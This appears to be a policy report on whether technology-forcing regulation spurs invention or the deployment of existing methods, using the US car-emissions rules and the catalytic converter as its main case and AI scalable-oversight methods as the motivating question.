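# Does technology-forcing regulation invent new methods or deploy existing ones? The historical record and AI oversight

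## What technology forcing means, and how to tell invention from deployment

Technology forcing is regulation that sets a requirement an industry cannot meet with the methods it uses at the time. A deadline and a penalty are supposed to bring a suitable method into use. The best-known examples are US limits on car exhaust. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (National Research Council, 2006) describes the vehicle standards of California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as typically technology forcing. Legislators and regulators have also made demanding rules for airbags, power-station smoke, refrigerants, motor fuel and electric cars.

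An industry may meet a technology-forcing requirement because somebody invented a new method, or because a working method already existed in a laboratory or another trade and the law gave firms a reason to buy it. The difference matters to anyone who would write an immature method into law. If forcing laws have regularly produced inventions, a legislator can reasonably demand a result that nobody yet knows how to reach. But if they have mostly brought existing prototypes into use, a law's success depends heavily on how good the prototype is when the law passes.

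Scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot check unaided, is a current candidate for a technology-forcing law. Two of these methods are debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing answers before a weaker judge, and amplification, in which a person or weak model answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI system. The published demonstrations of both have been small or artificial compared with the work that supervisors would use them on.

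### Technology following: California in the 1960s

The alternative to forcing is technology following, in which the government sets a requirement only after someone has shown a method that meets it. California began this way. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. According to the National Research Council, the county's lawyers told him that any requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was available on the market.

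In 1960 the state legislature created a board to deal with car exhaust and wrote much the same caution into the law. The California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board explained in its *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961) that the programme would apply to new cars within one year after the Board certified at least two devices. To be certified, a device had to meet the state's emission limits and satisfy the Board on cost, durability and how easily an inspector could tell whether it was working.

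Miller and Solomon (2009) write in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* that the state asked for two devices because it did not want to give the first inventor a monopoly. They point out that this also gave a carmaker reason to keep quiet about its own progress, since a second working device would start the compliance period.

In March 1964 the major carmakers told California that they could not meet its exhaust standard before 1967. In June the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers. The Board's *Resolutions Index* lists three catalytic converters and an afterburner that burned off the fumes with a direct flame. The device manufacturers had applied for approval between February and September 1961, so certification took about three years. Certification made controls compulsory for the 1966 model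 year. In August the carmakers announced that they would have engine modifications ready for 1966 after all, and said these were better than the add-on devices. They used none of the four certified devices, and Miller and Solomon report that many of the independent developers then left the field.

The carmakers probably already had those modifications, at least in prototype, since it seems unlikely that they invented and engineered them between June and August. The Justice Department suspected something similar, and in January 1969 it sued the carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to suppress competition in pollution controls. The parties settled that October, so no court fully tested the charge. However, the Board itself passed resolutions in 1964 thanking General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors for their active cooperation. Miller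 and Solomon, who work for an association of state air-quality agencies, also tell the story from the regulators' side.

After this experience, California abandoned technology following, and Congress did the same for cars in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The two-device rule had put controls on cars a year earlier than the industry had said was possible, but it did a poor job of rewarding the inventors.

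### Results or devices

Regulators also choose what a rule specifies. A performance standard sets a measurable result, such as grams of pollutant per mile, and leaves the method open. A technology standard names the device or method. Either can be technology forcing. *Environmental Policy and Technological Change* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2002), a survey of the economics, applies the term both to performance levels not currently thought feasible and to mandates for technologies that are not fully developed.

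With both forms, they argue, a regulator can usually assume that some improvement on current practice is possible but cannot know how much, and so must either ask for little or risk asking for something unachievable. They criticize technology standards more strongly because these tend to stop a field from advancing. A firm gains nothing by developing something better than the required device, and where the law demands the "best available" control, a firm that finds a better one may be held to a higher standard. They allow an exception for an outside supplier who patents better equipment, who could, in theory, have a ready market because the law would oblige the regulated firms to buy it. California's independent developers were counting on roughly this kind of market.

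Later work mostly agrees about performance standards. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) cites cross-country comparisons in which such standards were more likely than other designs to stimulate both innovation and the adoption of other people's innovations. But a performance standard does little if it is too lenient. American fuel-economy standards in the 1990s and 2000s were so loose that carmakers used their engineering to increase power and sold heavier vehicles.

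### Invention, development and diffusion

Most of this literature borrows its terms from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 distinguished invention (the first working-out of a new product or process), innovation (bringing it to market) and diffusion (its spread among users). Jaffe and colleagues point out that a firm can innovate without inventing anything, by commercialising an old idea that nobody had brought to market. A finding that "regulation stimulates innovation" therefore doesn't show whether anyone invented anything. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (Stewart 2010) blurs the distinction further by assuming, for simplicity, that invention comes before every innovation.

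The engineering between invention and deployment is more useful to study for this question. This report calls it development, meaning the work that turns a working prototype into something durable, affordable and producible in quantity. Shelf technology means a method that already worked in a prototype or in another industry when the government made the rule, but was not in general use. Induced invention means a new technical solution that would not have appeared, or would have appeared much later, without the rule. This last definition is hard to meet because it includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

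Four steps of maturity make the cases easier to compare:

1. Idea: someone has described the method, but nobody has made it work.
2. Laboratory demonstration: the method works under conditions that the experimenters chose or simplified.
3. Prototype tested in real conditions: a complete version has worked, in small numbers, in the setting where people would use it.
4. Product in use: manufacturers supply it in quantity and ordinary users depend on it.

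The distance from the third step to the fourth can be large. The 1964 afterburner was certified, but hardly anyone could buy it. The Board's staff recommended certification even though they had no adequate data on the device's life beyond 12,000 miles, no complete plan for servicing it after the first year, and no clear figure for its cost to the buyer. They wrote that approval implied "heavy reliance" on the applicant and the carmakers to scale up production, fix slight malfunctions and adapt the device to different models. Their summary survives in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), a collection of official papers that the carmakers' lawyers selected for a Supreme Court case. The same collection includes 1966 testimony by Louis Fuller, the Los Angeles air pollution officer, who told legislators that a device approved for used cars, apparently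 this one, would have cost around $85 to $90 when the law set a ceiling of $65.

### Two views of what regulation does

One view is that regulation mostly spreads existing methods. A firm facing a deadline wants the cheapest way to comply that it can count on, and research is neither cheap nor dependable. Stewart argues that firms therefore prefer small improvements to radical ones, because radical attempts more often produce what he calls "dud" inventions. Hart notes that rules requiring the best available control may spread the state of the art without pushing anyone beyond it, citing American rules in the 1990s on chlorine pollution from paper-making. Jaffe and colleagues do not state the view as a general law, but some of the findings they collect fit it. For instance, efficiency standards for home appliances worked largely by removing inefficient models from sale.

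Hart quotes René Kemp, a leading scholar of environmental innovation, and Serena Pontoglio as calling the "stimulus-response model" of regulation "too simple", and cites their view that whether regulation stimulates innovation depends on the circumstances. This counts against both the claim that strict rules reliably produce inventions and the claim that they never do.

Others argue that stringent rules do induce new methods. In 1985 Nicholas Ashford, Christine Ayers and Robert Stone called stringency "the most important factor influencing technological innovation", in a passage that Stewart quotes. If a rule demands more than existing methods can deliver, firms have to look for something else. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that managers follow routines and overlook profitable improvements, and that a new rule can prompt them to look for these. In their account, firms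 often found "innovation offsets", savings that covered some or all of the cost of complying. One of their cases was the manufacturer 3M, which had to cut solvent emissions by 90% and did so by switching to water-based coatings.

Economists have mostly doubted Porter and van der Linde's stronger claim, that regulation leaves firms better off. Karen Palmer and colleagues surveyed regulated firms in 1995, including some of Porter and van der Linde's success stories, and Jaffe and colleagues report that most said regulation had cost them money on balance. That finding is about profit, and a rule could cause a real invention and still cost the firm money. For the question of invention, a more serious problem is that the cases do not always show whether a firm invented a method or deployed an existing one. 3M's switch may have needed new chemistry, or the company may have adapted coatings that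 other firms already used, and Porter and van der Linde's argument does not depend on which.

The best recent evidence for induced invention comes from Rozendaal and Vollebergh's *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (2021), a study of patents by automotive firms from 2000 to 2016. Earlier studies had found no robust effect of fuel-economy standards on patenting. Rozendaal and Vollebergh suspected that the standards in those studies had been too weak to matter, because firms could comply with cheaper existing options. They measured stringency as the gap between the average manufacturer's current emissions and the most recently announced target, and counted it only where the target was mandatory and stricter than current performance. On that measure, tighter standards were associated with more clean patenting, an effect driven by patents on electric vehicles and hydrogen fuel cells.

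This partly reconciles the two views, since a weak rule would spread existing technology and a binding one could push firms to look beyond it. It doesn't settle how fast to tighten the rule. Stewart thinks a target that rises in stages produces incremental change, and may even discourage effort if firms learn that each success brings a stricter limit. Imposing the full requirement at once is more likely to produce radical innovation, but at a higher cost and with more failures. Hart, however, lists the expectation that rules will steadily tighten among twelve conditions that favour innovation, partly because it gives firms time to test new technology before they must rely on it.

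### An illustration: when would a firm pay for research?

A simple calculation shows why the same firm might invent under one rule and merely deploy under another. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose research costs C and succeeds with probability p. Without a new invention the firm has two options. It can comply using an existing method, at cost W, or it can ignore the rule and risk a penalty F, which the government enforces with probability q, for an expected cost of qF. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so its cost without the invention is min(W, qF). A successful invention saves that amount (ignoring what it costs to use the invention), and a failed one saves nothing. The research is therefore worth funding only if

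C < p × min(W, qF).

Let C = 100, p = 0.3 and F = 1,000.

| Existing method | Chance of enforcement (q) | Saving if research succeeds | Expected saving | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 900 | 270 | Funds the research |
| None | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | Does no research and risks the penalty |
| Costs W = 50 | 0.9 | 50 | 15 | Deploys the existing method |

If no method exists, research is worthwhile once the chance of enforcement (q) exceeds one in three. If a method exists and enforcement is likely (q = 0.9), research is worthwhile only if that method costs more than about 333. An existing method can therefore be quite expensive and still crowd out invention. Two of Hart's conditions fit here, that firms expect compliance to be costly and that they find the threat of enforcement credible. A third, that higher authorities are unlikely to make regulators relax, also works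 through q, because a firm that expects a court or legislature to rescue it will think the penalty improbable.

The calculation leaves out independent suppliers, which hope to sell an invention to the whole industry and may fund research that no single regulated firm would. It also leaves out the money a firm may spend on lobbying. Finally, it leaves out the effect of a technology-following rule like California's, under which carmakers faced no penalty until two devices existed, so a carmaker that developed one was helping to create its own obligation.

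### What the evidence can show

Nobody observes p or q in a real case, so historians have to infer them from what happened. The most direct evidence is prior art, meaning earlier patents, prototypes and uses in other industries. If a method was already working before the rule, the rule did not cause its invention, though it may still have caused its development or spread. The fair date to measure from is when firms first had good reason to expect a rule, which can be hard to identify. California's 1960 law promised a market to anyone who qualified, so the devices for which independent makers sought approval in 1961 were not necessarily shelf technology, even though controls became certain only three years later. The carmakers' appendix includes a 1958 report to the state legislature on progress in developing vehicle emission controls, so some of the work did predate the law.

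Patent counts can show whether inventive effort rose after that point. Patents are best dated by application, which is closer to the invention than the grant. But many inventions are never patented, and a count doesn't distinguish a patent on a better battery from one on a new principle. Rozendaal and Vollebergh reduced the problem of trivial patents by counting only inventions with patents in Europe, the United States and Japan. The result can also depend on the measure. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that industries which spent more on pollution control over time also spent more on research, but found no effect on their overall patenting.

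In 2001, David Popp used energy patents as a proxy for innovation and attributed about one-third of the fall in energy use that followed higher energy prices to new technology, and two-thirds to substitution within existing technology. Jaffe and colleagues suggest treating the one-third as a lower bound because patents measure innovation imperfectly. Popp studied prices, not mandates, so the figure doesn't carry over to technology-forcing laws, but his study is one of the few attempts to quantify the split.

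Falling costs are evidence of development but weak evidence of invention, since a product can become much cheaper through better manufacturing of an old design. Costs also often fall without any rule. Quality-adjusted refrigerator prices fell after the American efficiency standards of 1990 and 1993, but they had been falling before, and Jaffe and colleagues warn that the standards may even have slowed the decline.

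All of this depends on what would have happened without the rule, which is the hardest thing to establish. Researchers can model this counterfactual when they have enough data. Richard Newell and colleagues studied appliances on sale between 1958 and 1993 and found that a substantial part of the efficiency gain was simply associated with the passage of time. They also estimated that air conditioners and gas water heaters would have been a quarter to a half less efficient in 1993 if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level. Without such data, researchers can compare firms or countries that faced a binding rule with others that did not. For single historical cases even that is often impossible, and the judgement rests on prior art and on what engineers at the time thought they could do. The carmakers' statements of March and August 1964 are a reason to treat evidence of what engineers thought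 with some suspicion.

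## The catalytic converter: an old device and a new control system

A catalytic converter is a canister in a car's exhaust system where hot gases pass over a metal surface and react to form less harmful ones. Carmakers first put converters on mass-produced American cars in 1975, to comply with the Clean Air Act of 1970. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls the act probably the most famous piece of technology-forcing legislation in American history, and argues that few of the technologies that improved the car existed before it passed.

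The catalytic converter was only partly an existing technology. The 1975 version, the oxidation catalyst, removed two pollutants, and engineers had been working on it since the 1950s. Much more of the later three-way catalyst system was new. It removed a third pollutant as well and depended on electronic control of the engine's fuel supply. It went on sale in California in late 1976 and reached most new American cars by the early 1980s.

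### What the 1970 Act required

The Act covered three pollutants. Hydrocarbons in exhaust are mostly unburned fuel, and carbon monoxide comes from incompletely burned fuel. Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. Congress required a 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, translate these cuts into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

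These were performance standards. Earlier federal law had authorised only limits that existing technology could meet, and Congress knew it was departing from that approach. Judge Leventhal's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court case about the standards, quotes contemporary descriptions of them as "drastic medicine" that would "force the state of the art".

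Congress also gave the industry what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the EPA could suspend the limits for one year, but only if four conditions held. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or public health, and the companies had to have made "all good faith efforts" to comply. The applicant had to show that suitable technology was not available in time. The fourth condition was that a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences and any other information had not indicated that such technology was available.

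Politics strongly influenced the deadline. *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation* (Tao, Garnsey and colleagues, 2009) describes a "bidding war" between President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie. Muskie's first bill, in 1969, required only what existing technology could achieve. Nixon responded with a target for 1975 and a 90% cut as a research goal for 1980, and Muskie then moved the 90% cut forward to 1975. Carmakers normally took two and a half to seven years to develop and launch a vehicle, even when they already knew how to build it.

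### What existed before the Act

Eugène Houdry, an engineer who had earlier developed a major process for making petrol from crude oil, built a rudimentary catalytic converter in the 1950s after realising that cars were polluting the air in Los Angeles. Ann Carlson, a law professor, tells the story in *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone's air cleaner* (Resilience, 2026). Houdry's device did not work with leaded petrol, and nobody had tested it in severe cold or heat.

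The carmakers knew about the method too. In 1957 a research group from their trade association told a meeting of the Society of Automotive Engineers that oxidising catalysts were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history of the three-way catalyst written for the US Department of Transportation, also reports the group's warning not to expect converters on cars "at an early date". The prototypes had problems with noise, heat, size and slow warm-up, and lead in the fuel ruined the catalyst. Johnson writes that the society's members began to hear about exhaust catalysts in 1973, which seems to be at least sixteen years too late.

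By then catalytic converters were already on sale for other purposes, such as cleaning the exhaust of mining machinery. The three converters that California certified in 1964 came from partnerships between chemical companies and parts manufacturers: American Cyanamid with Walker, W.R. Grace with Norris Thermador, and Universal Oil Products with Arvin. According to Dexter, Chrysler's own engine modifications were cheaper than the converters, but the systems that General Motors, Ford and American Motors chose cost about the same. Price alone therefore doesn't explain why the carmakers turned the converters down.

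Platinum, the metal that most converters eventually used, was also already used in industry. In the early 1960s Universal Oil Products was using platinum catalysts to improve petrol. Its supplier, the British precious-metals company Johnson Matthey, set up a catalyst group in 1962. By the late 1960s that group was removing nitrogen oxides from the waste gas of nitric acid plants and smells from the exhaust of food factories.

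This part of the history comes from Tao and colleagues, who rely heavily on interviews with Gary Acres, the leader of Johnson Matthey's converter project, and on his publications. Acres later became the company's research director and was still consulting for it when they interviewed him. Tao and colleagues credit the company with developing the first automotive converter, which cannot be right given Houdry's work and the devices of 1964. Their account of the engineering is still useful, and some of the public events can be checked against other records.

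Before Congress acted, the oxidation catalyst had roughly reached the third step on the previous section's maturity scale, a prototype tested in real conditions. But it had been tested against an easier target. California's early standards required cuts of 70% in hydrocarbons and 57% in carbon monoxide, while the Act required cuts of 90% from the levels of 1970, when cars already had some controls.

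### Making the oxidation catalyst work in a car

The chemistry is simple. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up in it, and an oxidation catalyst helps oxygen in the exhaust to finish the burning that the engine left incomplete:

2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

hydrocarbons + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O

The second line is schematic, since exhaust contains many different hydrocarbons. Both reactions take place on the metal's surface, so anything that covers the surface stops them. Refiners added lead to petrol to prevent engine knock, and lead compounds in the exhaust bonded with the catalyst and disabled it fairly quickly.

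In 1957 the industry's researchers thought that developing a lead-resistant catalyst would be more practical than removing lead from the exhaust. The government eventually changed the fuel instead. Carlson reports that William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, ordered petrol stations to make unleaded petrol available by the start of 1975. This was probably the most important single step in bringing the converter into use. It was not an invention, and no carmaker could have taken it alone, because it required a different industry to change its product.

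Engineers also needed something to hold the catalyst. One option was a bed of small pellets, already used in industrial chemistry. The other was a monolith, a single block with many narrow channels running through it like a honeycomb. A monolith obstructs the exhaust less, heats up faster, and avoids the erosion that pellets suffer. Before the exhaust laws, companies were already working on honeycombs for industrial pollution control, and Tao and colleagues name early versions from DuPont and 3M's American Lava. Those versions suited mild, steady conditions but failed under the heat and mechanical shock in cars, where exhaust systems vibrate and can reach 1,000°C.

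The solution was a tougher ceramic honeycomb, which manufacturers made by extrusion (pushing the material through a shaped die). Accounts differ on who developed it. Tao and colleagues write, citing Acres, that the American company Corning licensed the extrusion process from ICI, a British chemical company. Two former ICI managers told them much the same, and said that ICI had developed and patented the honeycomb support. But the study's chronology, taken from Johnson Matthey's website, credits Corning with developing the ceramic support in 1972 and does not mention ICI.

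The ICI managers had some reason to claim the invention, while Acres, who worked for a competitor, had less. Both versions may be partly true. Perhaps ICI had the basic process and Corning turned it into a ceramic that could survive in a car. None of these accounts gives a date for ICI's work, so we can't tell whether the process already existed in 1970 or was developed in response to the new law. The honeycomb may not have been necessary anyway, because General Motors chose pellets for its own catalysts.

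A bare honeycomb has too little surface to spread the metal over. Johnson Matthey's engineers therefore mixed alumina, a rough and porous oxide of aluminium, into a slurry with water and coated the channels with it. They dried and baked this "washcoat" to fix it in place. It was difficult to coat narrow channels evenly without blocking them, and the company had to do it thousands of times a day. It solved the problem with a conveyor belt that carried the blocks through a waterfall of washcoat.

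Finally, developers had to choose a metal for the catalyst. Base metals such as copper were cheaper than platinum, and car companies in particular worked hard on them. But sulphur in petrol poisoned these metals, and their high-surface-area coatings eroded at high temperatures. They also needed more heat to start working, which was a problem because the American test began with a cold engine. ICI chose base metals before it had adequate evidence, spent millions of pounds, and failed to meet the requirements.

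Nearly all of this was development in the sense used here. Engineers took a reaction, a family of metals and a type of support already in use, and made them durable and cheap enough for cars. A patent dispute also suggests that the basic combination was not new. Engelhard, an American rival of Johnson Matthey, claimed patent rights over the use of a monolith, alumina and a platinum metal to clean vehicle exhaust. Johnson Matthey challenged the patent, arguing that someone had already published the idea, and Engelhard eventually granted free licences to Johnson Matthey and others. The licences are weaker evidence than a court ruling would be, and the account comes from Johnson Matthey's side.

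### The suspension hearings

Volvo applied for a one-year suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. At the EPA's hearings that April, the carmakers said they had no technology that could meet the standards and was ready for mass production. Some of their suppliers disagreed. According to Dexter, Engelhard said it had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the 1975 limits and saw no reason it would not last 50,000. Ford, which had been developing the device with Engelhard, replied that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975.

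Later in 1972 Engelhard announced that a converter had completed the full 50,000 miles. Ford repeated its objection and added that Engelhard had not followed the official driving cycle, even though Ford had by then contracted to buy up to 60% of its converters from the company. Engelhard officials told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for contradicting Chrysler in public. Chrysler said its reasons were economic.

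These arguments were hard to settle because nobody outside the companies knew how far the technology had advanced. The 1969 settlement of the government's conspiracy case had barred the carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, says this created an information vacuum, which the EPA filled through its hearings and technical assessments between 1972 and 1975.

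The evidence in 1972 was fairly poor. The EPA had results from about 500 test cars, 384 from vehicle manufacturers and 116 from manufacturers of catalysts and other devices. Only one car had met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and none had run for 50,000 miles. Tao and colleagues say that Johnson Matthey had already shown the EPA, before the hearings, that it could meet the 1975 standards. The company may have done so with a fairly fresh catalyst, but the court record contains no evidence that any catalyst had lasted 50,000 miles.

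Ruckelshaus nevertheless refused the suspension on 12 May 1972. He considered only cars with precious-metal oxidation catalysts, the most effective system at the time, and predicted how they would perform after further work. The central step was to multiply a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor to estimate its emissions at 50,000 miles. If emissions doubled over that distance, for instance, a car could emit no more than about 0.2 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles to stay within the limit of 0.41.

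He then raised the predictions to allow for traces of lead in the fuel and for "prototype-to-production slippage", the tendency of ordinary cars to perform worse than hand-built prototypes. He lowered them for cars that the companies had tuned to emit less nitrogen oxide than the 1975 rules required, and again because owners would be allowed to replace the catalyst once. After these adjustments, he concluded that the companies had not shown that the technology was unavailable.

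The National Academy of Sciences, by contrast, had found that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", though it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed if the rules allowed for catalyst replacement, low-lead fuel and averaging emissions across the cars produced.

### International Harvester and the delays

Four manufacturers sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington decided the case in February 1973. The companies argued that "available" technology meant technology that existed when they applied. Judge Leventhal, writing for the court, rejected this argument. Because engineers could keep improving a system during the roughly two years before production, the EPA could consider what they would probably achieve. But its forecasts had to be reasonable, and the law did not permit "crystal ball" inquiry.

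The EPA lost on the second point. According to LexPlug's summary of *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the agency had to show that its method was reliable, particularly where it disagreed with experts and where wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. Leventhal began his opinion by noting that about 28% of American workers outside farming made their living from the car industry and its products. The court declined to order a suspension of the deadline, according to ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, and Dexter reports that it told the EPA to hold new hearings. The EPA granted the suspension itself that April. Carlson is therefore mistaken in writing that the court ordered Ruckelshaus to extend the deadline.

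The limits then moved several times:

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 1973 | EPA suspends the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits | Interim national limits of 1.5 and 15 grams per mile for 1975 |
| July 1973 | EPA suspends the nitrogen oxide limit | The 0.4 limit moves from 1976 to 1977 |
| 1974 | Congress amends the Act | The original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits move to 1977, and the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978 |
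| Early 1975 | EPA grants another year because of concern about sulphates from converters | The original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits move to 1978 |
| 1977 | Congress amends the Act again | Full hydrocarbon cut by 1980 and carbon monoxide cut by 1981; nitrogen oxide limit relaxed to 1.0 for 1981 |

The delays did not let carmakers avoid the converter. Dexter notes that the EPA set the interim limits to strongly encourage its use, especially in California, which was allowed to set stricter limits than the rest of the country. Carlson argues that California's role deserves more credit than it usually gets. When Ruckelshaus approved the state's rules in 1973, he reasoned that they would keep up momentum while "minimizing risks incident to national introduction of a new technology". California became a large trial that was fairly safe for the industry, since a failure there would not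 have stopped car sales in the rest of the country.

General Motors fitted converters to all its 1975 cars, including small ones that could have met the interim limits without them. Chrysler fitted them to 75% of its cars, Ford to 70% and American Motors to about a third. The converters added around $110 to the price of a car. General Motors had told Congress that better fuel economy would offset the cost, because with a converter engineers no longer had to tune the engine so heavily for low emissions.

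### Credibility

Companies invested heavily in meeting a standard that they were also trying to have postponed. Gerard and Lave (2005) partly explain why in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*. According to Tao and colleagues' summary, they argue that a technology-forcing rule does not guarantee a breakthrough, and that the outcome depends on credible enforcement, competition that drives research, and how uncertain the technology is.

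Köhler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), in a passage reprinted as *Regulator credibility*, report that General Motors and Ford spent heavily on research and equipment. They say Chrysler may have held back because it did not believe the regulators would enforce the Act. In the previous section's calculation, that would mean Chrysler put a lower value on q, the chance of enforcement, and so had less reason to pay for research.

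In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the emission standards with the federal airbag mandate and again attribute much of the difference to how the government implemented each rule. The central point, as Lee and colleagues report it from an earlier version of the comparison, is that the EPA needed an act of Congress to delay its standards, while the agency responsible for airbags could delay its own. This overlooks the escape hatch, which let the EPA grant one-year delays without Congress, as it did in 1973 and 1975. Only longer delays and any lasting relaxation required an act of Congress.

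Some good evidence supports the argument. One observer in 1975 put General Motors' investment in oxidation catalysts at about $215 million. By 1973 the company reportedly planned to fit converters to some cars even if Congress froze the standards, so its spending had given it a reason to defend the rule. The evidence on Chrysler is less clear. Dexter describes Chrysler as working on a "lean-burn" engine that would meet the limits without a converter, which suggests it may have been counting on a different method as well as doubting enforcement.

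The EPA was probably more credible about the general direction of regulation than about the exact limits. The government postponed the standards four times, which made its threat look less credible, and in 1976 the president of General Motors said publicly that his company would build its 1978 cars to the 1977 standards whatever the government did. A carmaker could reasonably expect another year's delay, but by 1973 it could not expect to sell most of its cars in 1975 without better controls.

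Lee and colleagues raise another objection, that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box" by assuming that the carmakers could develop it in the time allowed. This objection seems right, since the converter of 1975 had a working predecessor from at least 1964. Without one, strong enforcement might have produced only penalties, or an earlier retreat by Congress.

Competition also mattered. Tao and colleagues compare the carmakers' position to a prisoner's dilemma: if none of them met the standard, the government could hardly shut down the whole industry, but a company that failed while others succeeded might face penalties. So they all had an interest in saying that nobody could comply. Engelhard and Johnson Matthey undermined that claim because they wanted to sell catalysts. Honda undermined it too, with its CVCC engine, which the EPA certified in December 1972 as meeting the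 original 1975 limits without a converter. Each cylinder had a small extra chamber with a fuel-rich mixture that was easy to ignite, and the flame from it ignited a much leaner mixture in the main chamber.

### Why the three-way catalyst needed a new kind of control

Nitrogen oxides are a different sort of problem. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide need more oxygen, and nitrogen oxides have to lose it. A catalyst containing rhodium can use one pollutant to remove another:

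2CO + 2NO → 2CO₂ + N₂

The three-way catalyst does both jobs in one canister, but only if the exhaust contains the right amount of oxygen. If the engine burns a lean mixture, with more air than the fuel needs, the carbon monoxide reacts with the spare oxygen and the nitrogen oxides pass through. If the mixture is rich, there is plenty of carbon monoxide to react with the nitrogen oxides but too little oxygen to clean up the remaining carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. All three reactions work well only in a narrow band around the point where there is just enough air to burn all the fuel. Dexter puts that point at about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel.

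Engineers describe the mixture by the ratio

λ = actual air-fuel ratio ÷ ratio needed for complete burning

so the three-way catalyst needs λ to stay very close to 1. Chrysler's lean-burn engine ran at an air-fuel ratio of about 18, or λ = 1.24 on Dexter's figure, and Honda's at about 20, or λ = 1.38. Neither could have used a three-way catalyst in that form. Both engines reduced nitrogen oxides to some extent without one, but neither could meet the strictest limit without extra devices that might have spoiled its performance. The 0.4 standard was officially neutral between methods, but in practice it ruled out two of the main alternatives to the catalyst.

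An ordinary carburettor could not keep the mixture of air and fuel steady enough. Johnson Matthey and Volkswagen tried a platinum-rhodium catalyst on a Beetle with open-loop fuel injection, which sets the amount of fuel in advance without measuring the result. This combination had only a limited ability to reduce all three pollutants.

Closed-loop control solved this problem. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust detects whether the engine has just burned a lean or a rich mixture and signals an electronic controller, which adds fuel if there is too much oxygen and cuts it back if there is too little. The sensor then measures the effect, and the cycle repeats continuously while the car is running, so the mixture keeps returning to the narrow band even as the driver accelerates or the engine wears.

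### From "a theoretical possibility" to production

Universal Oil Products proposed a three-way converter in 1973. In early 1975 General Motors' vice president for environmental affairs still called it "a theoretical possibility". The first production system came from Volvo and Saab in Sweden, the German parts manufacturer Bosch, and Engelhard. Bosch supplied the sensor and fuel injection, and Engelhard supplied a catalyst with about five parts platinum to one part rhodium.

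California's air regulators published test results for a Volvo with this system, called Lambda-Sond, in June 1976. Four cars averaged 0.20 grams per mile of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, after an allowance for 50,000 miles of deterioration. These results were well below the original limits for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, and slightly below the limit for carbon monoxide. The cars also averaged 21.6 miles per gallon, better than the dirtier Volvos sold in other states. Carmakers had been controlling nitrogen oxides by delaying the spark and feeding some exhaust back into the engine, which reduced fuel economy and performance. The new system made both measures unnecessary.

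Volvo's results came from four-cylinder cars, and American manufacturers mostly needed systems for larger engines, so the results did not show that every car could comply. Bosch's sensor lasted about 15,000 miles, so an owner would have to replace it three times to cover 50,000. Platinum and rhodium came mainly from South Africa and the Soviet Union, which worried American planners. Still, General Motors and Ford sold some cars with three-way converters in California from the 1978 model year, and by late 1979 versions for six- and eight-cylinder engines were on the market. According to a report published by the California Air Resources Board, the general switch to three-way converters took place between 1979 and 1981.

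Dexter gives the Swedish companies a large part of the credit. Rising wages and a strong currency were hurting their American sales, and they chose to compete with better technology. He thinks it quite possible that, without foreign manufacturers, nobody would have shown that the system was practical for mass production and Congress would have weakened the standards.

### Which parts were new?

| Part | Before the 1970 Act | After the Act | Judgement |
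|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | Houdry's prototype; three devices certified in 1964 | Versions that lasted 50,000 miles on unleaded fuel | Shelf technology and development |
| Ceramic honeycomb | Industrial versions that failed in cars | Tougher extruded version | Development, possibly with some invention |
| Platinum-rhodium catalyst for nitrogen oxides | Catalysts that cleaned waste gas from acid plants | Johnson Matthey patent filed in 1971; Engelhard's version on sale by late 1976 | Known chemistry in a new use |
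| Electronic fuel injection | On some cars from the late 1960s | Bosch adapted it to follow the sensor | Borrowed |
| Exhaust oxygen sensor | Origin unclear | Bosch version that lasted 15,000 miles | Probably new in this form |
| Closed-loop control of the mixture for a catalyst | No known production car | Volvo and Saab, late 1976 | Best candidate for induced invention |

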